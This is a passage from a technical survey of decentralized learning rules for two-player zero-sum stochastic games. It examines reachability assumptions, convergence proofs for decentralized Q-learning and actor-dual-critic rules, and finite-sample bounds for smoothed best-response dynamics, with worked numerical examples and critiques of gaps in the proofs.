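Payoff-based learners also need representative samples. If both players fix their policies, the share of time spent in each state usually settles to a long-run value, and these values together form the stationary distribution. The mixing time is the number of rounds until the probabilities of being in each state are close to that distribution, wherever play started. Some theorems assume a bound on the mixing time that holds for all policies.

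A finite L does not imply such a bound. A game that alternates between A and B has L = 1 but never mixes, because anyone who knows the starting state can always tell which state the game is in. Nor does such a bound imply a finite L. The variant mixes quickly under all policies, since the distance from the stationary distribution at least halves every round. But if player 1 never leaves A, the stationary distribution puts all its weight on A, and the players learn nothing more about B.

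According to Zhang, a 2024 paper by Chen and co-authors requires a finite L and aperiodicity under every pair of deterministic policies. Aperiodicity rules out fixed cycles like the alternation between A and B. The actor-dual-critic rule of Donmez and colleagues has the strongest condition, which is that every one-step transition must have positive probability under every action pair. If the smallest of these probabilities is p, L is at most 1/p, which is exactly 4 in the two-state game. Each state can also follow itself, so there are no fixed cycles. However, this condition excludes any game with a map, such as one in which a robot moves one square at a time.

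| Condition | Used by | Two-state game | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some route links any two states | Sayin and colleagues, temperature above a floor | Yes | Yes |
| One policy pair reaches every state and mixes | Ouhamma and Kamgarpour | Yes | Yes |
| Finite diameter | *A Bayesian Learning Algorithm for Unknown Zero-sum Stochastic Games* | Yes, D = 2 | For player 1 only |
| Every route works, or equivalently L is finite | Sayin and colleagues, temperature going to zero; Wei and colleagues; Cai and colleagues; Zhang | Yes, L = 4 | No |
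| Finite L and aperiodicity | Chen and co-authors (2024) | Yes | No |
| Every one-step transition is possible | Donmez and colleagues | Yes | No |

Each condition implies those above it, except that a finite L or a finite diameter does not guarantee mixing.

### One good policy is enough

A 2008 result by Auer, Jaksch and Ortner for a single learner requires only that, for each pair of states, some policy leads from one to the other in bounded expected time. In a game, the opponent may prevent the learner from reaching some states. Ouhamma and Kamgarpour give an example with three states in which player 2 can keep player 1 out of one state by always choosing the same action.

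They still obtain a finite-sample guarantee, provided that under some reference policy pair, play can reach every state from every other and has a finite mixing time. The players need not know this pair. If one exists, the pair in which both players choose their actions uniformly at random also qualifies, because it allows every transition that the reference pair allows. The condition therefore adds only the absence of a fixed cycle to the weakest condition in the table.

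Chen and colleagues had already used a single-policy condition with softmax responses, but their guarantee left a smoothing bias. Ouhamma and Kamgarpour keep the structure of that algorithm and replace the softmax. Play consists of T episodes of K rounds each. At the start of an episode, each player sets its action estimates to zero and its policy to even mixing, while its value estimates stay fixed until the episode ends. In each round a player does the following:

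1. It moves its policy at every state a small step towards a smoothed best response to its action estimates.
2. It draws an action from the new policy.
3. It observes the reward and the next state, and moves the estimate for the action just played towards the reward plus the discounted value estimate of the next state.

When the episode ends, the player sets the value estimate of each state to the average of its action estimates there, weighted by its policy. The next episode begins in whatever state the game has reached.

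The smoothed best response uses Tsallis entropy, a family of randomness measures from statistical physics that includes the ordinary entropy behind softmax as a limiting case. With the member of the family used here, the response is the policy w that maximises

Σ w(a) q(a) + (4/η) Σ √w(a), summing over the player's actions a.

The parameter η is the inverse of a temperature. Setting the derivative for each action equal to a common constant x gives

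w(a) = 4 / [η (x − q(a))]²,

where x is the number above all the estimates that makes the probabilities sum to one. An action's probability therefore falls roughly with the square of its disadvantage, whereas under softmax it falls exponentially. For two actions with estimates of 1 and 0, the worse action gets the following probabilities.

| η | Temperature 1/η | Softmax | Tsallis response |
|---|---|---|---|
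| 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.000045 | 0.028 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.00038 |

The extra exploration adds little smoothing bias. With two actions, a player using the Tsallis response loses at most about 1.66/η in expected payoff, compared with 0.69/η for softmax.

If all estimates lie between −D and D, the Tsallis response gives each of n actions a probability of at least 1/(√n + ηD)². The same lower bound holds for the stored policy, for the same reason as in the actor-dual-critic rule. (Ouhamma and Kamgarpour's formula has ηD/2 instead of ηD, which seems to account for only half the possible spread of the estimates, but this changes only constants.) In the variant with η = 10, player 1 leaves A with probability at least 1 in 1,715, while the corresponding bound for softmax is about 1 in 5 × 10³⁴.

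### What the weaker assumption costs

The floor on action probabilities gives a lower bound on how often the players visit each state and an upper bound on the mixing time. Ouhamma and Kamgarpour then bound the Nash gap by the sum of three errors. The first comes from the starting value estimates and shrinks by a factor of (1 + γ)/2 per episode. The second comes from the limited length of an episode, and the third is the smoothing bias, of order 1/η.

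The second error determines how many rounds are needed. Its bound contains the square of the mixing time, which contributes η²⁴, and the ratio of the two step sizes, which contributes η¹⁵. The bound is therefore of order η³⁹/√K, up to logarithms. Choosing η = K^(1/80) makes both this bound and the smoothing bias of order K^(−1/80). Reaching a Nash gap of ε then takes episodes of about K = ε^(−80) rounds, and the number of episodes grows only like log(1/ε). With softmax, the second error would grow exponentially in η, so η could grow only about as fast as log K, and K would have to be exponential in 1/ε.

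A polynomial bound that doesn't assume a uniform hitting time is a theoretical advance, but the rate has no practical use. Ignoring constants, the bound requires 10⁸⁰ rounds per episode for a gap of 0.1, whereas Zhang's bound, which assumes a uniform hitting time, grows like ε^(−4). With episodes of a billion rounds, the recommended η is only 1.3, so the players would still smooth heavily.

To set the step sizes, the players must also know how often the reference pair visits its least-visited state and how fast the pair mixes. Ouhamma and Kamgarpour acknowledge that these numbers are usually unknown and suggest estimating them. Both players must also use the same episode length. The companion guarantee against a fixed opponent requires the learner to have some policy that still links all the states. In the variant, the guarantee therefore doesn't cover player 2 against an opponent who never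 leaves A.

The exponent of 80 is doubtful because the proof of the bound on visits has a gap. The lemma states that if player 1 gives every action a probability of at least δ₁ and player 2 at least δ₂, then each state's long-run share of visits is at least δ₁δ₂ times the smallest share under the reference pair. The proof, in the full version by Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2023), compares play over k rounds but includes the factor δ₁δ₂ only once, although the players choose new actions in every round.

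The lemma can fail, for example in a corridor of four rooms connected by three doors. In each of the first three rooms, player 1 can go forward or return to the start. From the fourth room, play always returns to the start, and player 2's actions have no effect anywhere. If both players mix evenly between their actions, the fourth room gets 1/15 of the visits. If each player's less likely action instead has probability 0.01, and player 1's less likely action is going forward, the lemma would guarantee the fourth room about 6.7 visits per million rounds. It gets only about one, because player 1 must make the unlikely choice three times in a row to reach it.

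The natural fix is to include the factor once for each round. The mixing-time bound in Ouhamma and Kamgarpour's full version already does this with the term (δ₁δ₂)ʳ, where r is the number of rounds after which the reference pair could have reached any state from any starting point. The sample complexity would then probably still be polynomial in 1/ε for any given game, but the exponent would grow with r.

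## Why do the two-timescale rules converge?

Even if the estimates stay bounded and every state is visited infinitely often, the players' strategies could still cycle forever, as the greedy players' strategies did in matching pennies. The convergence proofs rule this out by comparing the noisy updates with a differential equation whose solutions converge.

### When a differential equation describes the updates

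Write all the estimates as one vector x. Sayin and colleagues rely on a theorem that follows from results by Benaïm (1999), in *Dynamics of stochastic approximation algorithms*, about updates of the form

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + αₖ [ F(xₖ) + errorₖ + noiseₖ ].

The theorem compares x with the solutions of dx/dt = F(x). It assumes the following:

1. The step sizes αₖ have an infinite sum, and their squares have a finite sum.
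2. The estimates x stay bounded.
3. The field F is Lipschitz.
4. The noise averages out. Take any stretch of updates whose step sizes add up to at most K. The sum of αₖ × noiseₖ over such a stretch tends to zero as the stretch starts later, for every K.
5. The error tends to zero.
6. The differential equation has a Lyapunov function V. It is continuous and non-negative, falls strictly along every solution while it is positive, and stays at zero once it gets there.

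With probability 1, all limit points of x then lie in the set where V is zero.

The running total of the step sizes acts as a clock. With steps of c^(−0.9) after c visits, one unit of time takes about 630 visits starting at visit 1,000, and about 280,000 visits starting at visit one million. If the noise in each sample has a standard deviation of 1, the accumulated noise over that unit has a standard deviation of about 0.04 in the first case and 0.002 in the second. The field F acts for the same amount of time in both cases, so its effect eventually dominates the noise.

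A learning rule can fail to converge even if every solution of its differential equation converges. For example, a point might always move clockwise around a circle, slowing down as it nears the top and stopping there. Every solution ends at the top, but a tiny nudge past it sends the point round again, so noise could keep it circling forever. A Lyapunov function V excludes such cases, because the point would have to return to a higher value of V to go round again, and vanishing noise can't push it that far.

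### One equation for each state

Sayin and colleagues apply the theorem to one state s at a time. If the value estimates v̂₁ and v̂₂ of the two players stood still, they would define a fixed stage game in s, with payoffs

Q₁(a, b) = r(s, a, b) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a, b) v̂₁(s′) for player 1,

Q₂(a, b) = −r(s, a, b) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a, b) v̂₂(s′) for player 2.

Once the cap on the normalised step has stopped binding, the action estimates in s follow, on average,

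dq₁(a)/dt = Σ π₂(b) Q₁(a, b) − q₁(a), summing over b,

dq₂(b)/dt = Σ π₁(a) Q₂(a, b) − q₂(b), summing over a.

These are the equations of individual Q-learning, with the stage games in place of the reward table. The values and the temperature do change, so the proof includes them in x as extra components with zero derivative and counts their actual movements as part of the error, which has to vanish.

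This setting has three obstacles that a matrix game does not: states are updated at uneven rates, the two players' value estimates need not sum to zero, and a player's action estimates may not match any policy the opponent could have.

The uneven updates matter for the error. Between two visits to s, the game may visit another state s′ many times, and each visit can move the value estimate there by up to 2D times the slow step, where D is the bound on the estimates. Relative to the fast step in s, the total movement is at most

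2D × (rounds between the visits to s) × β / α,

where β is the slow step for the current visit count of s′ and α is the fast step for the visit count of s. The usual requirement that β/α tend to zero controls this ratio only if the two counts are equal.

Sayin and colleagues' stronger condition allows for unequal counts. For any fraction M below 1 and any tolerance, the slow step after Mc visits must be smaller than the tolerance times the fast step after c visits, once c is large enough. The required c may grow only polynomially as the tolerance shrinks. A longer gap between visits to s requires a smaller tolerance, but the probability of a gap falls geometrically with its length, which outweighs any polynomial growth in the required c.

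If s′ gets a fifth as many visits as s, the ratio falls below 0.1 after about 10¹⁷ visits to s with exponents of 0.9 and 1, but after only about 6,000 with exponents of 0.55 and 1. Either choice meets the theorem's condition, which only requires the ratio to become small eventually.

### Estimates that match no opponent

The convergence argument for matching pennies worked because the chase terms cancelled, and they cancelled because the rewards summed to zero. In a Markov game the two stage games sum to

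Q₁(a, b) + Q₂(a, b) = γ Σ p(s′ | s, a, b) [ v̂₁(s′) + v̂₂(s′) ].

The rewards cancel, leaving only the mismatch between the players' value estimates. By Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem, no uncoupled rule converges in every kind of game, so the proof has to use the fact that these stage games are close to zero-sum, and then show that they get closer.

The action estimates can also be inconsistent with any belief about how player 2 plays. In state A of the two-state game, with value estimates of zero, if player 1 believed that player 2 chose action 1 with probability y, player 1 would expect 2y − 1 from action 1 and 1 − 2y from action 2. These sum to zero for every y, but in the earlier example player 1's estimates after one visit were 0.4 and 0, which sum to 0.4.

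To deal with this, Sayin and colleagues add two imaginary quantities to the equations, z₁ and z₂, which are running averages of the players' policies:

dz₁/dt = π₁ − z₁ and dz₂/dt = π₂ − z₂.

Neither player computes them, and they have no effect on the estimates. But player 1's estimates can now be compared with the payoffs it would get against z₂. Write Q₁z₂ for the list of those payoffs. Subtracting the equations gives

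d(q₁ − Q₁z₂)/dt = (Q₁π₂ − q₁) − (Q₁π₂ − Q₁z₂) = −(q₁ − Q₁z₂).

The discrepancy therefore decays like e^(−t), as it does for individual Q-learning in a matrix game.

### The Lyapunov function

Suppose player 1 has m actions in this state and player 2 has n. Define

S = τ log Σ exp(q₁(a)/τ) + τ log Σ exp(q₂(b)/τ),

ζ = max |Q₁(a, b) + Q₂(a, b)| + τ log(mn),

with the maximum over all pairs of actions. The Lyapunov function is

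V = [ S − κζ ]₊ + |q₁ − Q₁z₂|² + |q₂ − Q₂z₁|²,

where [ · ]₊ replaces a negative number by zero and κ is any fixed number between 1 and 1/γ.

The two squares are the discrepancies from the previous step, and they vanish on their own. Each logarithm in S is a smooth version of the player's highest estimate and exceeds it by at most τ times the logarithm of the number of actions. So S is roughly what player 1 expects from its best action plus what player 2 expects from its best action. In a zero-sum game, these expectations can't both be right if their total is positive. If the stage game is zero-sum and the estimates match the averages, the two highest estimates add up to exactly the Nash gap of (z₁, z₂) in that game, which is why the final theorem is about average policies.

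The first part of the allowance ζ covers how far the stage games are from being zero-sum, and the second covers the smoothing.

To see that S falls, note that the derivative of τ log Σ exp(q₁(a)/τ) with respect to q₁(a) is the softmax probability π₁(a). Therefore

dS/dt = Σ π₁(a) dq₁(a)/dt + Σ π₂(b) dq₂(b)/dt

= Σ π₁(a) π₂(b) [ Q₁(a, b) + Q₂(a, b) ] − Σ π₁(a) q₁(a) − Σ π₂(b) q₂(b).

The last two sums equal S minus τ times the entropies of the two policies. The entropies add up to at most log(mn), so

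dS/dt ≤ −S + ζ.

S therefore falls whenever it is above ζ, and in particular whenever S − κζ is positive. The chase terms contribute only through Q₁ + Q₂, which is zero in a matrix game. For matching pennies, with estimates equal to the averages and κ = 1, the bracket is τ times the earlier function log cosh(u/2τ) + log cosh(w/2τ).

For example, suppose that in matching pennies at temperature 0.1, player 1's average policy gives action 1 a probability of 1/4, player 2's gives it 3/4, and both players' estimates match these averages. Each player then expects to win 0.5 per round, so S is 1, while ζ is only 0.139. With κ = 1.1, the bracket starts at 0.85 and reaches zero within 4.1 units of time. With steps of c^(−0.9), and ignoring noise, that time runs from visit 1,000 to about visit 6,600.

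The set where V is zero is usually a region rather than a single point. For games that are exactly zero-sum, Hofbauer and Hopkins found a Lyapunov function in 2005 that guarantees smoothed best responses converge to a single Nash distribution. Here the stage games are zero-sum only in the limit, and for arbitrary payoffs the equations may not converge to a single point. Sayin and colleagues' function V is less precise, but it covers all these games.

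### The players' values come to agree

The slow updates move v̂₁(s) + v̂₂(s) towards

Σ π₁(a) q₁(a) + Σ π₂(b) q₂(b).

This target is at most S, so it is eventually at most κζ, apart from a vanishing error. It also has a lower limit of −κζ, because each player's softmax response does about as well against the opponent's average policy as the player's own average policy would.

Let d be the largest value of |v̂₁ + v̂₂| at any state. The first part of ζ is at most γd, so every target lies within

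κγd + κτ log(mn)

of zero. Since κγ is below 1, a large mismatch shrinks. It keeps shrinking until it is at most κτ log(mn)/(1 − κγ), using the state with the most action pairs. This is the reason for the upper limit on κ. With a discount factor of 1/2, two actions each and κ close to 1, the remaining mismatch is at most about 2.8τ. As the temperature goes to zero, the stage games become exactly zero-sum.

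### Back to Shapley

Player 1's slow update can now be written as a noisy version of value iteration:

v̂₁(s) ← v̂₁(s) + β [ (Tv̂₁)(s) − v̂₁(s) + e(s) ].

Here T is Shapley's operator, and e(s) is the tracking error, the difference between the payoff player 1 expects from its softmax policy and the value of its stage game. A player who computed that value directly, as in minimax-Q, would have no tracking error.

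The tracking error is small for the reasons already given. Player 1's estimates match its payoffs against z₂, so its expectation is within τ log m of the best it could do against z₂. This best payoff is at least the value of the stage game, and exceeds it by at most the Nash gap of the averages, plus a correction for the mismatch. Adding up all the allowances, Sayin and colleagues find that |e(s)| is eventually at most

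τ log(mn) × (2 + κ − κγ)/(1 − κγ),

which is about 6.9τ in the case of two actions each and a discount factor of 1/2.

The last step must handle updates that reach one state at a time, in an order that depends on play. Tsitsiklis (1994) proved general convergence results for such updates in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, and Sayin and colleagues use a variant. Suppose the discount factor γ is 1/2, the tracking error is at most 0.1 and no value estimate is off by more than 4. Because T halves the largest error, every update moves its estimate towards a target that is off by at most ½ × 4 + 0.1 = 2.1. After enough visits to every state, no estimate is off by much more than 2.1. The targets are then off by at most about 1.15, then 0.675, and so on down to 0.2. The order of the visits affects how long each stage takes, but not the bound it reaches. In general, a tracking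 error of at most e leaves a value error of at most e/(1 − γ).

### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 1 of Sayin and colleagues covers two players who both use decentralized Q-learning. If the temperature falls to a positive floor τ, and some route links any two states, then with probability 1 each player's value estimates end up within

τ log(mn) × (2 + κ − κγ) / [ (1 − κγ)(1 − γ) ]

of the equilibrium values. The theorem also covers weighted averages of the past softmax policies, which follow the same fast steps as the action estimates and correspond to z₁ and z₂. The amount that either player could gain by deviating from these averages also ends up below a multiple of τ. If the temperature goes to zero on a suitable schedule, and every route works, both errors go to zero.

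The multiples grow quickly with the discount factor. With two actions per player and κ close to 1, they are as follows.

| Discount factor | Limit on the error in the values | Limit on one player's gain against the averages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14τ | 78τ |
| 0.8 | 76τ | 1,400τ |
| 0.9 | 290τ | 11,000τ |

In the two-state game, no player can gain more than 8, so the limit of 78τ is informative only at temperatures τ below about 0.1.

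The actual errors can be far smaller than the theorem allows. In the two-state game, the equilibrium is even mixing, which softmax reproduces exactly, so the rule can settle there with no error at any temperature. The equilibrium is uneven for the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), which has a value of 4/3 when played forever with a discount factor of 1/2. At temperature 0.1, the value at the softmax fixed point is only about 0.003 lower, whereas the theorem allows an error of 1.4.

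The guarantee doesn't cover the policies the players use, which can change a lot at a low temperature even when the estimates barely change. Suppose both of a player's actions in matching pennies are worth the same, but one estimate is 0.02 too high. At temperature 0.01, the player chooses that action 88% of the time. An opponent who noticed could win an average of 0.76 per round, although the player's estimate of the game's value is off by less than 0.02.

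The average policies are smoother than the policies being played. With fast steps of c^(−0.9), the average after a million visits to a state mostly reflects the last few hundred thousand policies used there, so a brief swing hardly affects it. A player could easily compute its own average policy, but playing it would be a different learning rule, and the theorem would no longer apply.

### How slowly the temperature must fall

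Sayin and colleagues give two basic schedules. If τ₀ is the starting temperature and τ the floor, the temperature after c visits can be

τ₀/c + (1 − 1/c) τ.

To reach zero, the schedule has to be much slower. Its inverse grows with the logarithm of the number of visits:

1/τ_c = 1/τ₀ + (ρθ/4D) log c,

where ρ is the exponent of the fast step and θ is a positive number below 2 − 1/ρ.

The logarithm comes from dividing by action probabilities, which can be as low as about exp(−2D/τ)/n with n actions. This division can multiply the square of the noise by n² exp(4D/τ). For the noise to average out, the sum of α² exp(4D/τ) over all visits must be finite, so exp(4D/τ) can grow no faster than a power of c, and 1/τ can grow no faster than a constant multiple of log c.

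In the two-state game, D is 4. With ρ = 0.9, θ = 0.7 and a starting temperature of 1, the temperature is still 0.65 after a million visits to a state. It takes about 10¹¹ visits to reach 0.5 and about 10⁹⁹ to reach 0.1. Even with the most favourable exponents, reaching 0.1 would take more than 10⁶² visits.

Starting at a temperature of 0.1 avoids the wait but makes the constants in the proof much larger. The factor exp(4D/τ₀) in the noise bound rises from about 9 million to about 10⁶⁹. The cap on the normalised step may keep binding for about 10⁶⁰ visits, compared with 2.8 million for a starting temperature of 1. These are worst-case figures, but the "vanishing" temperature is still nearly constant over any realistic amount of play.

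The proof for a vanishing temperature also seems to have a gap. Sayin and colleagues argue that the field is Lipschitz because it is smooth and the estimates stay in a bounded range. This argument holds if the temperature stays above a positive constant. But with two actions, the slope of softmax can be as large as 1/(4τ), so no single Lipschitz constant works as τ goes to zero, and Benaïm's theorem as stated above doesn't apply. The gap looks repairable by replacing the limiting equation with a set-valued one, in which a player with tied estimates may use any mixture of the tied actions. By the same calculation as before, V still decreases along the solutions of this equation when τ is set to zero.

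### Simulations of decentralized Q-learning

Sayin and colleagues tested the rule on randomly generated games with five states, three actions per player and a discount factor of 0.6. They used step sizes of c^(−0.9) and 1/c and averaged over 20 runs. The value estimates settled near the equilibrium values when the transitions met the weaker reachability condition and the temperature had a floor of 0.0002. They converged to those values when the transitions met the stronger condition and the temperature followed the vanishing schedule. The spread between runs narrowed over time.

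The results are good evidence that the rule works, but they don't really test the difference between the two temperature schedules. The first schedule has a floor, but it started at 45,000, so after a million visits to a state the temperature was still 0.045, more than 200 times the floor. The second started at 0.07 and would have fallen only to 0.066 by then, which is still higher than the first. Sayin and colleagues say they chose the starting temperatures to produce "aesthetic plots".

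The games were also simpler than the number of states suggests. The random rewards in state s were scaled by exp(s²), so rewards in state 5 were about 8,000 times larger than those in state 4. In the other four states, immediate rewards were negligible by comparison, and the players competed almost entirely over how soon the game would return to state 5. This does test the value estimates, but only state 5 has a substantial payoff table of its own.

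A larger experiment had 20 states, ten actions per player and a discount factor of 0.5. The plots show one trial for each of the two reachability conditions. Player 2's value estimates approached the equilibrium values, and the sums of the two players' estimates approached zero, as expected from the proof. Both temperature schedules started at 0.1. One decreased toward zero, and the other followed the same schedule down to a floor of 0.02. Reaching that floor would take about 10³⁶³ visits, so the two temperatures were identical in practice.

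After a million visits to a state, that common temperature would be about 0.094. If it stayed there, Theorem 1 would allow an error of 4.3 in the values, which is more than the game's largest possible value of 4. So the rule performs much better in these games than the theorem guarantees, and the theorem doesn't explain why.

### The actor-dual-critic theorem

Donmez and colleagues prove a guarantee for the policies actually in use. Suppose that both players follow the actor-dual-critic rule in a zero-sum game where every one-step transition has positive probability. Then, with probability 1, the amount that either player could gain by changing its policy is eventually at most

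2εM/(1 − γ)²,

plus an amount that vanishes, where ε is the exploration rate and M is the size of the largest expected reward. In the two-state game with ε = 0.1, this is 1.6.

Donmez and colleagues treat exploration as part of the game's rules. In their modified game, a random action replaces the player's chosen action with probability ε, so epsilon-greedy responses become ordinary best responses. They show that the policies, with the exploration removed, approach an equilibrium of this modified game.

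In the original game, a player can gain further only by not exploring. This changes the expected immediate reward by at most 2εM and the expected value of the next state by at most 2εM/(1 − γ), which the player discounts by γ. The two changes total at most 2εM/(1 − γ) per round. Summing over the discounted rounds multiplies this bound by 1/(1 − γ), so the player can gain at most 2εM/(1 − γ)² overall.

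The bound can be very pessimistic here too. If the equilibrium policies already give each of a player's n actions a probability above ε/n, they satisfy the exploration requirement and are still an equilibrium of the modified game, so the limiting policies have no exploration error. This holds for any ε below 2/3 in the game with matrix rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), where both players should use their first action a third of the time. Softmax is biased in that game at every positive temperature. Exploration does cause error when the equilibrium requires a player never to use some action.

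The mismatch between the players' values is also easier to handle. In this rule, the action estimates change faster than the policies, so player 1's estimates are eventually close to its payoffs against player 2's current policy. The slow critics then move v̂₁(s) + v̂₂(s) towards a number close to

Σ π₁(a) π₂(b) [ Q₁(a, b) + Q₂(a, b) ],

which is at most γ times the largest mismatch at any state. The mismatch therefore shrinks to zero without any help from a Lyapunov function. In decentralized Q-learning, each player values its current response against the opponent's average policy, and so both can be too optimistic at the same time.

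The rest of the proof applies the three-speed argument to the modified game, where the slow critics follow Shapley's iteration.

Donmez and colleagues only sketch this proof, saying that space was limited and that the result is intuitive given earlier work. They devote most of the analysis to games in which all players share the same rewards. One equation in the sketch is slightly wrong because it omits the payoff from rounds in which both players explore at once, which happens with probability ε². Restoring the term doesn't undermine the result, because the values still contract by a factor of γ. The argument is plausible, but a reader who wants a complete proof has to assemble it from several papers that analyse somewhat different rules.

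In Donmez and colleagues' zero-sum experiments, an exploration rate of only 0.002 was enough to bring the gap, averaged over ten trials, below this bound. Over ten million rounds, with three actions and three equally visited states, a player would still try its least likely action at least about 2,200 times in each state, which helps explain why so little exploration was enough. Decentralized Q-learning did about as well, although Theorem 1 would guarantee only that the gain is at most 0.43 at the temperature floor of 0.0002.

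## How many samples do best-response schemes need?

The theorems about decentralized Q-learning and the actor-dual-critic rule describe what happens as the number of rounds goes to infinity. They would still be true if the players learned nothing in the first trillion rounds, and they are little help in telling good step sizes from terrible ones. For example, Donmez and colleagues' theorem is the same with or without the factor of 10 in their slow critic's step.

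A finite-sample bound gives a number of rounds after which the expected Nash gap (its average over runs of the game) is at most some chosen ε. Since the gap is never negative, it then exceeds 10ε in at most a tenth of the runs. In 2023, Chen and colleagues proved the first such bounds for best-response rules that use only a player's own payoffs and treat both players alike.

### Smoothing twice

Their rule for matrix games is called doubly smoothed best-response dynamics. Each player stores an estimate q(a) for each of its actions, starting at zero, and a policy π, which starts out even. In each round a player does the following:

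1. It moves its policy a small step towards a smoothed best response: π ← π + β [ σ(q) − π ], where σ(q) is the softmax policy for its estimates at temperature τ.
2. It draws an action a from the new policy, plays it and receives a reward r.
3. It updates the estimate for that action only: q(a) ← q(a) + α [ r − q(a) ].

The first kind of smoothing, the small step β, keeps the policy from changing abruptly, so the opponent's estimates have time to adjust. The second, softmax, keeps the player sampling every action, whereas with a hard maximum the policy could drift towards a single one.

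Suppose two players use this rule in matching pennies with α = 0.2, β = 0.02 and τ = 1, and both happen to play action 1 first. Player 1's estimate for action 1 rises to 0.2. The softmax response would give that action a probability of 0.55, but player 1's probability of playing it rises only from 0.5 to 0.501. Under individual Q-learning with the same α, it would have risen to 0.599.

Leslie and Collins proposed a rule of this form in 2003, in which the ratio β/α tends to zero. Chen and colleagues keep the ratio fixed at a small constant c, so the policies always change more slowly than the estimates by the same factor.

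The rule doesn't divide the step by the action's probability, so its estimates stay bounded without a cap, but the estimate for a rarely used action changes slowly. The policies must change more slowly than the slowest estimate, so c must be smaller than the lowest probability that any action can have.

### An inner loop and an outer loop

For Markov games, Chen and colleagues run this rule inside the two-loop structure that Ouhamma and Kamgarpour later borrowed. During the inner loop, which lasts K rounds, each player's value estimates v̂ stay fixed, and so do the stage games they define. The players learn these stage games by the matrix-game rule, except that the target for an action estimate is now r + γ v̂(s′). When the K rounds are over, the outer loop updates the value of every state:

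v̂(s) ← Σ π(a | s) q(s, a), summing over the player's own actions.

If the inner loop brings the policies close to an equilibrium of the stage game and the action estimates are accurate, this sum is close to the value of the stage game. The outer loop then approximates Shapley's value iteration. With perfect inner loops, the values in the two-state game would be within 0.004 of the correct ones after eight outer loops. The number of outer loops therefore grows only like log(1/ε), and almost all of the samples needed are due to the length of each inner loop.

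In the 2023 version, the players reset their action estimates and policies at the start of every inner loop. *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lets the players keep them from one loop to the next. This should save a lot of relearning in the later loops, when the values barely change, although the bound still covers the case where each loop starts badly.

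Both players must use the same K and begin their loops in the same round. Suppose that in the two-state game, player 1 finishes its first loop before player 2 and raises its value for B from 0 to 1, while player 2 still values B at 0 instead of −1. The payoffs in the players' stage games then sum to between 1/8 and 3/8 instead of zero. The rule might well still work despite such mismatches, but the proof relies on both players' value estimates changing at the same moment.

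Chen and colleagues call the rule independent because the players exchange no messages during play, and they point out that some competing methods require coordination during sampling. A shared loop length K is still a mild form of coordination, comparable to the shared step sizes in decentralized Q-learning. It is more demanding in one respect, because the right K depends on how accurate the players want to be, so two players with different targets would choose different loop lengths. The permitted ratio c also depends on the number of states, the larger of the two players' action counts and how rarely the least-visited state can occur. The players therefore need to know more beforehand than is apparent from the update lines.

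### Four errors that feed each other

The proof follows four quantities:

- W is the error in the value estimates: the largest error at any state, added up over the two players.
- d is the mismatch, the largest |v̂₁ + v̂₂| at any state.
- G is the regularised Nash gap of the stage games, at the worst state. This is the Nash gap when each player's payoff includes τ times the entropy of its policy.
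- E is the sum of the squared errors in the action estimates, compared with their correct values for the current policies and stage games.

If all four are small, so is the Nash gap. With rewards between −1 and 1 and at most m actions per player, the later paper by Chen and colleagues shows that the gap is at most

4 (W + 2d + G + 2τ log m) / (1 − γ).

Each quantity is a Lyapunov function that would shrink if the others were zero. The table below omits the constants that multiply the errors that increase each quantity.

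| Quantity | Shrinks by a factor of | Pushed up by |
|---|---|---|
| W, value error | γ per outer loop | d, G, √E and τ log m |
| d, mismatch | γ per outer loop | √E |
| G, regularised gap | 1 − ¾β per round | β², βE and βd² |
| E, estimate error | 1 − μℓα per round | βG and α², up to logarithms |

Here ℓ is the lowest probability that a player's policy can give an action, and μ is the lowest long-run share of visits that any state can have. Their product is the lowest possible long-run rate at which a player tries a particular action in a particular state.

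The line for the mismatch follows much as it did for the actor-dual-critic rule. With exact action estimates, the players' new values for a state would sum to at most γd. Errors in the estimates add at most √E for each player, so

new d ≤ γd + 2√E.

The Lyapunov function that Sayin and colleagues use for decentralized Q-learning subtracts an allowance for the mismatch. This is enough to prove that the mismatch eventually becomes small, but it doesn't show how quickly. Treating d as a fourth quantity with its own inequality gives the rate.

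No line in the table can be solved alone. Replacing G in the last line with its largest possible value would separate the lines, but Chen and colleagues explain that this wastes samples, because it uses a constant to bound a quantity that goes to zero. With that bound, the estimate error E settles at a level proportional to c, and more rounds don't reduce it further. The players would have to let c shrink, as in a two-timescale rule, and that slows convergence.

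Their own proof uses the inequalities for G and E twice. Adding them shows that both quantities fall to the order of d², apart from terms that vanish as K grows. This bound on E is still too weak, because if √E were known only to be at most d, then with γ = 1/2 the mismatch could grow by a factor of 2.5 in each outer loop. The proof then substitutes the improved bound on G into the inequality for E. Since G is multiplied by β there, while E shrinks at a rate proportional to α, √E is at most a constant times √c × d, again apart from vanishing terms. If c is small enough to make this d/8, each loop multiplies the mismatch by at most ½ + ¼ = ¾, apart from those terms. Bounding d then bounds E and G, and finally W.

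The proof also uses the floor ℓ to bound the curvature of G. The slope of the entropy becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero, so a small policy step there could change G a lot. Softmax keeps the probabilities away from zero, but the curvature of G can still be as large as about τ/ℓ.

### Sampling from a policy that keeps changing

The players learn their action estimates from a single run of play in which the policies change every round, but standard results about this kind of learning assume fixed policies.

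Chen and colleagues compare the actual run with an imagined one in which the players froze their policies z rounds ago. One error arises because the real policies have changed since then, though each probability has moved by at most zβ. The other arises because the imagined run still depends on the state in which it began. The number of rounds needed to reduce this second error to β grows only like log(1/β), so if z is set to that number, both errors go to zero as β does.

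In the two-state game, the influence of the starting state shrinks by at least a factor of four each round, whatever the players do. With β = 0.0001, z is therefore 7 rounds, and no probability changes by more than 0.0007 in those rounds.

How fast the starting state loses its influence can depend on the temperature, and the two papers handle this differently. The 2023 paper assumes only that one policy pair reaches every state and mixes, so its bound on the mixing time grows as ℓ shrinks. In the variant of the two-state game where only player 1 can move play out of A and rewards are scaled down to at most 1, the influence of the starting state at least halves each round. Yet at temperature 1 the bound is about 6,200 times the mixing time under even play, and at temperature 0.1 it is about 10³⁵ times that mixing time.

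The later paper requires every deterministic policy pair to reach all states without a fixed cycle. This assumption makes μ and the mixing time independent of the temperature but excludes the variant.

### Accuracy up to a bias

For matrix games, the 2023 theorem bounds the expected Nash gap after K rounds, with steps of order 1/k, by

(a constant)/K + 2τ log m.

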